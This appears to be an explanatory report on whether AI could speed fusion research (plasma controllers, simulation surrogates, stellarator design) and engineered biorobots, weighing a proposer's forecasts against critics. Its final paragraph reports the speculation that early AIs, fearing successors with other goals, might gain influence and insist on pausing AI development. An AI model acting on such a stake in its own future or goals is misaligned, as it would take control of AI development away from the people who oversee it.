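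Newer work tries to automate the start of an experiment. In *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development*, Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues (2026) trained a controller in a simulation of the Chinese tokamak EAST. The controller adjusts the magnets and the gas supply every thousandth of a second. It has to enlarge a small plasma that rests against the inner wall, then move it off the wall so that the escaping heat flows to a chosen part of the machine. Its reward depends mainly on the target it is furthest from meeting, which stops it from sacrificing one target to do better on another.

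In 1,024 simulated trials of at most 1.2 seconds each, the controller pulled the plasma free in 86 per cent and kept it free to the end in 58 per cent. Of the trials with the lowest third of target currents, 73 per cent lasted to the end, compared with 28 per cent for the highest third. Adishchev and colleagues think some of the failed combinations may be impossible without extra heating.

Designers now have to retune a controller whenever they change a planned experiment. With this one, they could instead enter new targets and run one simulation. Next Step Fusion, the Luxembourg company behind the work, has already tested another simulation-trained controller on DIII-D itself, according to NS Energy's *AI Brings Smarter Control to Fusion*. That controller worked directly from the machine's magnetic sensors. Such tools could help researchers learn more from each day on a tokamak, but people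 would still have to build the machines.

### Simulating the plasma

Researchers also spend time waiting for computers. A full simulation of a plasma can take days or months. Suppose a researcher spends nine months of the year thinking and three waiting for simulations. If thinking became a hundred times as fast but the simulations took as long as before, the year's work would still take just over three months, a speed-up of less than fourfold.

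AI can shorten this wait by learning to imitate the simulation. *GyroSwin* (Paischer, Galletti and colleagues, 2025) did this for turbulence, which carries heat out of the plasma and partly determines how large a reactor must be. The full calculation tracks particles in five dimensions, three for position and two for velocity. Engineers often use simpler models instead, which leave out important interactions between eddies.

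GyroSwin was trained on full simulations to predict how the plasma changes from one moment to the next. *A Shortcut to Statistically Steady-State Turbulence with Flow Matching* (2026) describes it as the first such model to work in all five dimensions. GyroSwin runs about a thousand times as fast as the original program, and it predicted the heat flow better than the simpler models engineers use. The speed-up applies to simulations that assume electrons respond instantly and don't track them. Full simulations still take too much computing for many uses, according to *A Pre-trained Variational Autoencoder for Gyrokinetic Plasma Turbulence Surrogate Modeling* (2026), which tests another way to imitate them.

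Commonwealth Fusion Systems is working with Google DeepMind on TORAX, an open-source program that combines several AI models to simulate a plasma. The company wants to use TORAX to find good ways to run its SPARC fusion machine before it is fully switched on, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind partners with fusion startup* (2025). That could save weeks of trial and error on an expensive machine. But simulations can't confirm that SPARC's plasma will behave as the models predict.

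An AI model that imitates a simulation also copies its mistakes, so it needs experimental measurements to correct them. The Clean Air Task Force (CATF 2026) argues that AI's value to fusion depends on whether governments and companies build the experiments that produce these measurements. Faster AI could make new experimental machines more valuable, because researchers could use the results sooner.

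### Designing stellarators

Stellarators could gain more from computing than tokamaks, because their magnetic field comes almost entirely from magnets outside the plasma. Designers can therefore settle more of the machine's behaviour before building it. The hard part is finding a field shape that holds heat well, keeps the plasma stable and is possible to build.

*ConStellaration* (2025) introduced a public collection of stellarator designs from Proxima Fusion, with three test problems for optimisation programs. *Diffusion for Fusion* (2025) used a type of AI also used to generate images to produce stellarator designs with characteristics absent from its training data.

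In *Agentic Stage-One Stellarator Optimization*, Zhang, Meng and Xu (2026) used a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to help optimize stellarator designs. The model chose which design to change, what to improve and how much computing to use. An ordinary physics program then did the calculation, and fixed rules determined whether the result was acceptable. The number of designs that met all the requirements rose from 5 of 23 at the start to 19 after eight rounds.

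The typical design's error in magnetic symmetry fell by more than half. Its sharpest curve became nearly twice as gentle, just enough to meet the limit. Zhang and colleagues call the work a proof of concept. They did not compare the AI's speed with a human expert's, and they left magnet design to a later stage.

Designers also need to know where fast particles will escape and hit the wall. According to *Generative modeling for fusion* (2026), this calculation takes so long that designers usually do it only after choosing a shape. The paper supplies data for training faster models. If AI made the calculation much faster, designers could reject bad shapes much earlier.

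Most of this work is about confining the plasma. The US Department of Energy (DOE) lists confinement as one of six linked challenges, according to ANS's *DOE publishes 26 Genesis Mission AI challenges for energy and national security* (2026). The others are structural materials, the surfaces that face the plasma, the fuel cycle, blankets, and the engineering of the whole plant. The department wants simulations that cover all six together. AI has made the most visible progress on confinement, which has the most simulations to learn from, while the other challenges depend more on physical tests.

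### Simulating living cells

Biorobot designers would need to predict how a change in DNA affects a whole body. Researchers attempt this for the simplest organisms with whole-cell simulations, which calculate the chemistry inside a single cell. In 2012 a team at Stanford modelled a bacterium with 525 genes by linking 28 smaller models of processes such as copying DNA and making proteins. In 79 per cent of cases, the model correctly predicted whether the cell could live without a particular gene.

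In work first released in 2025, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated a bacterium with fewer than 500 genes through its whole 105-minute life cycle, including growth and division in three dimensions. The results matched several measurements, including how long the cell takes to divide. Simulating one cycle took several days on powerful graphics chips, dozens of times longer than the real cell takes.

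A 100-kilogram animal has about 50 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated than this bacterium. Even with one chip per cell, simulating the animal this way would take five million times as many AI chips as the industry made in 2025. A useful simulator would have to omit nearly all the detail but keep whatever makes a design fail.

Virtual-cell models learn from measurements of gene activity in millions of cells, then predict how a cell will respond to a drug or a change in one of its genes. The Arc Institute trained its State model, released in 2025, on data from about 170 million undisturbed cells and more than 100 million that researchers had altered or treated.

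These models are poor at predicting the effects of genetic changes that weren't in their training data. A study published in *Nature Methods* in August 2025 tested several of them on the effects of altering two genes at once. None did better than adding the known effects of altering each gene alone. The real effects often differ from that sum, and those differences matter most to someone designing a new organism.

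The Arc Institute also held a public contest to predict how human stem cells respond when researchers turn down particular genes. The contest ended in December 2025 and drew more than a thousand teams. Some participants showed that they could raise their scores by exploiting the scoring rules, so a high score was weak evidence of biological understanding.

Predicting a body from its DNA is a much larger problem than predicting gene activity. Biologists know how the tiny worm *C. elegans* grows from one cell to 959, division by division, and they mapped its nervous system in 1986. Yet nobody can predict the worm's body from its DNA. Making that prediction would be a good early test for any simulator meant to design biorobots.

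### Could biorobots arrive in one or two years?

The proposer predicts a biological workforce the size of humanity one or two years after AI research becomes a hundred times as fast. This forecast relies on simulation. The AI systems would first spend the equivalent of 100 to 200 years of human research on biology and simulation software, which would take one to two years at that speed. The proposer allows only months for physical experiments.

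One critic replied that mistakes in biology take a long time to show up. A programmer can find a fault, fix it and run the new version within hours, but an organism may work for weeks or months before something goes wrong. The speed of development therefore depends on how long it takes to grow a biorobot and see whether it does useful work.

By the proposer's figures, breeding enough flies for a single biorobot takes 33 days, starting from one gram. Two weeks for metamorphosis and four weeks of trials bring each round to 75 days, so five rounds would take about a year and twenty about four years. The less exotic design, which grows to full size like a pig, would need about nine months per round, or 15 years for twenty rounds.

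Testing many designs in each round would reduce the number of rounds. This worked well for the AI-designed viruses, which fit in a small dish. It would be harder with biorobots, because 300 of them would weigh 30 tonnes and need housing.

The proposer suggests finding most of the faults in simulation. Experiments would mainly be used to correct the simulator, which could then test thousands of designs without growing them. This would replace physical testing time with computing time, which AI can shorten. But a fault that takes a month to appear in a living animal would also take a month of simulated time to appear, so the simulator would have to run much faster than real time.

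The critic doubted that a simulator could predict organisms unlike any it had been checked against, and compared the problem to weather forecasting. DeepMind trained a model to forecast rain from British radar images. The critic expected the model to forecast American weather worse than conventional methods do, however clever its engineers were. Two hundred years of studying British weather would help somewhat, the critic thought, but probably not enough to make money from forecasts of American harvests.

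The proposer replied that the simulators would have to rely on basic physics and chemistry as well as biological data. Air does obey the same laws in both countries, so a physical weather model can work in either. Biologists also know the basic laws of chemistry, but no computer is close to being able to simulate an animal atom by atom. Any practical simulator needs approximations, and someone must check that they still hold in a new kind of body. The test of altered gene pairs supports the critic, at least for models that learn mainly from data.

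The critic who thought that designing an animal would take superhuman AI added that even with a good simulator, the AI would still have to find a working design. With two versions of each gene, just 100 genes give about 10³⁰ combinations. Evolution and engineers both improve designs that already work instead of searching every combination, but there is no working biorobot to start from.

The same critic went too far in arguing that superhuman AI would make biorobots unnecessary. Such an AI might still lack workers and factories, so biorobots could still be useful to it. The critic's point about finding a design is stronger, because the proposer's forecast relies on AI of roughly human ability doing a lot of research quickly. The estimate that the problem would take humans one or two hundred years of research is itself a guess.

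### How fast does AI make research today?

By October 2026, nobody had published a measured speed-up close to a hundredfold for whole research projects. In early 2025 METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, ran a trial in which 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks, with AI allowed on a randomly chosen subset. The programmers took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed, though they believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster.

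AI systems have improved a lot since then. METR repeated the trial with newer tools and reported in February 2026 that AI seemed to save time. It estimated savings of 18 per cent for programmers from the original trial and 4 per cent for new participants, but the uncertainty range for each estimate included zero. METR thought the real gain was probably larger, partly because some programmers left tasks out of the trial if they didn't want to do them without AI.

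Surveys give higher estimates of productivity gains. In early 2026, Anthropic surveyed 16 of its staff, and the median estimate was that AI had doubled their productivity. Such estimates need caution because participants in METR's first trial were wrong about whether AI had helped them. Faster programming also speeds up research only to the extent that programming was slowing it down.

By the formula for thinking time, if AI did a quarter of a laboratory's work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go 1.33 times as fast. If AI did nine tenths, research would go ten times as fast. A hundredfold speed-up would require AI to do at least 99 per cent. Progress could therefore look modest for years and then accelerate sharply as AI took over the last few tasks.

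The US government is officially aiming for far less than the proposer assumes. DOE's *Genesis Mission* is meant to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade. It connects AI systems with supercomputers and laboratories, and DOE reports that one set of AI research agents has already worked on designing fuel capsules for laser fusion.

| Speed-up in thinking | Fusion, 5 years of thinking and 10 of physical work | Thinking needed for biorobots |
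|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 12.5 years | 50 to 100 years |
| 10 times | 10.5 years | 10 to 20 years |
| 100 times | 10.1 years | 1 to 2 years |

The assumption that AI speeds up research a hundredfold has little effect on the estimate for fusion, but the estimate for biorobots depends on it almost entirely. If AI only doubled the pace of research, fusion would still arrive two and a half years sooner, but biorobots would not arrive until the second half of the century or later.

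### Estimating one technology at a time

Many forecasts of rapid progress omit these details. Epoch AI quotes the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who expects a vast population of superhuman AI systems to develop near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology within a year or two. Epoch AI considers it plausible that AI will improve very quickly once it automates AI research, but is less sure that more and better researchers would be enough to develop such technologies.

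Forecasters can define a technology, state their assumptions about AI, and then estimate the time or resources the AI would need to develop it. The assumptions cover what the AI can do, how many copies there are, how fast they run and what machines they control. Forecasters can vary these assumptions to see which ones most affect the estimate. Epoch AI knew of only one public example of this method, Binder's analysis of fast-growing solar power.

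Epoch AI suggests that forecasters start by imagining a billion AIs as good as the best human experts, which is easier than imagining a superintelligence. This is its answer to the common objection that nobody can predict what a superintelligence would invent. Smarter AIs could also build any technology that these expert-level AIs could build within a few years. If the expert-level AIs couldn't build it, the remaining disagreement would be about a specific ability they lacked.

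Engineers have sometimes predicted technologies well in this way. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket first reached space. Arthur C. Clarke described a worldwide system of communication satellites about 19 years before one worked. Both men showed that a technology was possible but left open when anyone would build it. Epoch AI acknowledges that it picked successful predictions and that the full record might look worse.

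The method suits fusion fairly well, because engineers can list the machines and tests that a power station needs. It also helps explain why fruit flies are weak evidence for biorobots. Epoch AI accepts that flies prove physical things can double within days, but doubts that we can infer much from them about what AI could build. A proper estimate of biorobots would need a design for the merged body, which nobody has.

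### Estimates for fusion and biotechnology

Forecasters seldom state what they assume about advanced AI when they publish dates for fusion, such as Cowley's late 2030s for a pilot plant. Suppose AI that does research a hundred times as fast as people arrived in 2030, simulation replaced one experimental machine, and robots halved construction time. On the earlier figures, a pilot plant could be built and tested by about 2034. If Cowley's ten years of testing were still needed after that, commercial plants would arrive around 2044, only about six years before his date of 2050.

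A shorter testing period would bring that forward. AI could inspect every part, predict failures and plan repairs, and ten pilot plants would reveal rare faults sooner than one. But running ten plants for one year can't show what happens to a wall in its tenth year. Owners could build without that evidence and replace the walls often, which would be expensive but might be acceptable if speed mattered more than cost.

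For biotechnology, the proposer's estimate of one to two years is the only one that assumes a hundredfold research speed-up. Adding five 75-day rounds of tests and the time to breed the full workforce would raise it to between two and three and a half years. Twenty rounds instead of five would raise it to between five and six and a half years. Both ranges assume that the thinking takes no more than 200 human years and that merging flies is possible.

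The two longer forum estimates are compatible with the proposer's. The optimistic one was based on a fast-growing number of human researchers, and its 100 to 200 years would shrink to one or two if AI did the same work a hundred times faster. The pessimistic one was for humanity without AI. The disagreement is about how much those years of research would achieve without many more experiments.

### Choosing to go slower

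People may also decide to pause, which would delay completion by the full length of the pause however fast the AI works. A two-year pause would lengthen a ten-year fusion programme by a fifth, but it would double or triple the length of a biorobot programme that could otherwise finish in one or two years.

In December 2024, 38 scientists called in *Science* for a halt to work towards mirror bacteria, which no one could yet make. The molecules of such bacteria would be mirror images of those in ordinary life, and the scientists feared that immune systems would fail to recognise the bacteria and that nothing would control their spread. Engineered flies that double every two days would raise similar fears about escape, and a government could reasonably demand years of trials in sealed buildings. Fusion plants can't reproduce on their own, so the case for delaying them is weaker.

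The proposer also suggested that AI systems might want to slow AI development. An early AI somewhat smarter than people could, like humanity, be in danger from a more powerful successor that might not share its goals. If such AIs gained enough influence, they might insist on a pause until someone learned how to make powerful AI safe, which could take many years. This assumes that they would care about their own future or goals, recognise the danger and agree with one another. Competing companies and governments understand many of the same risks and still find it hard to stop.
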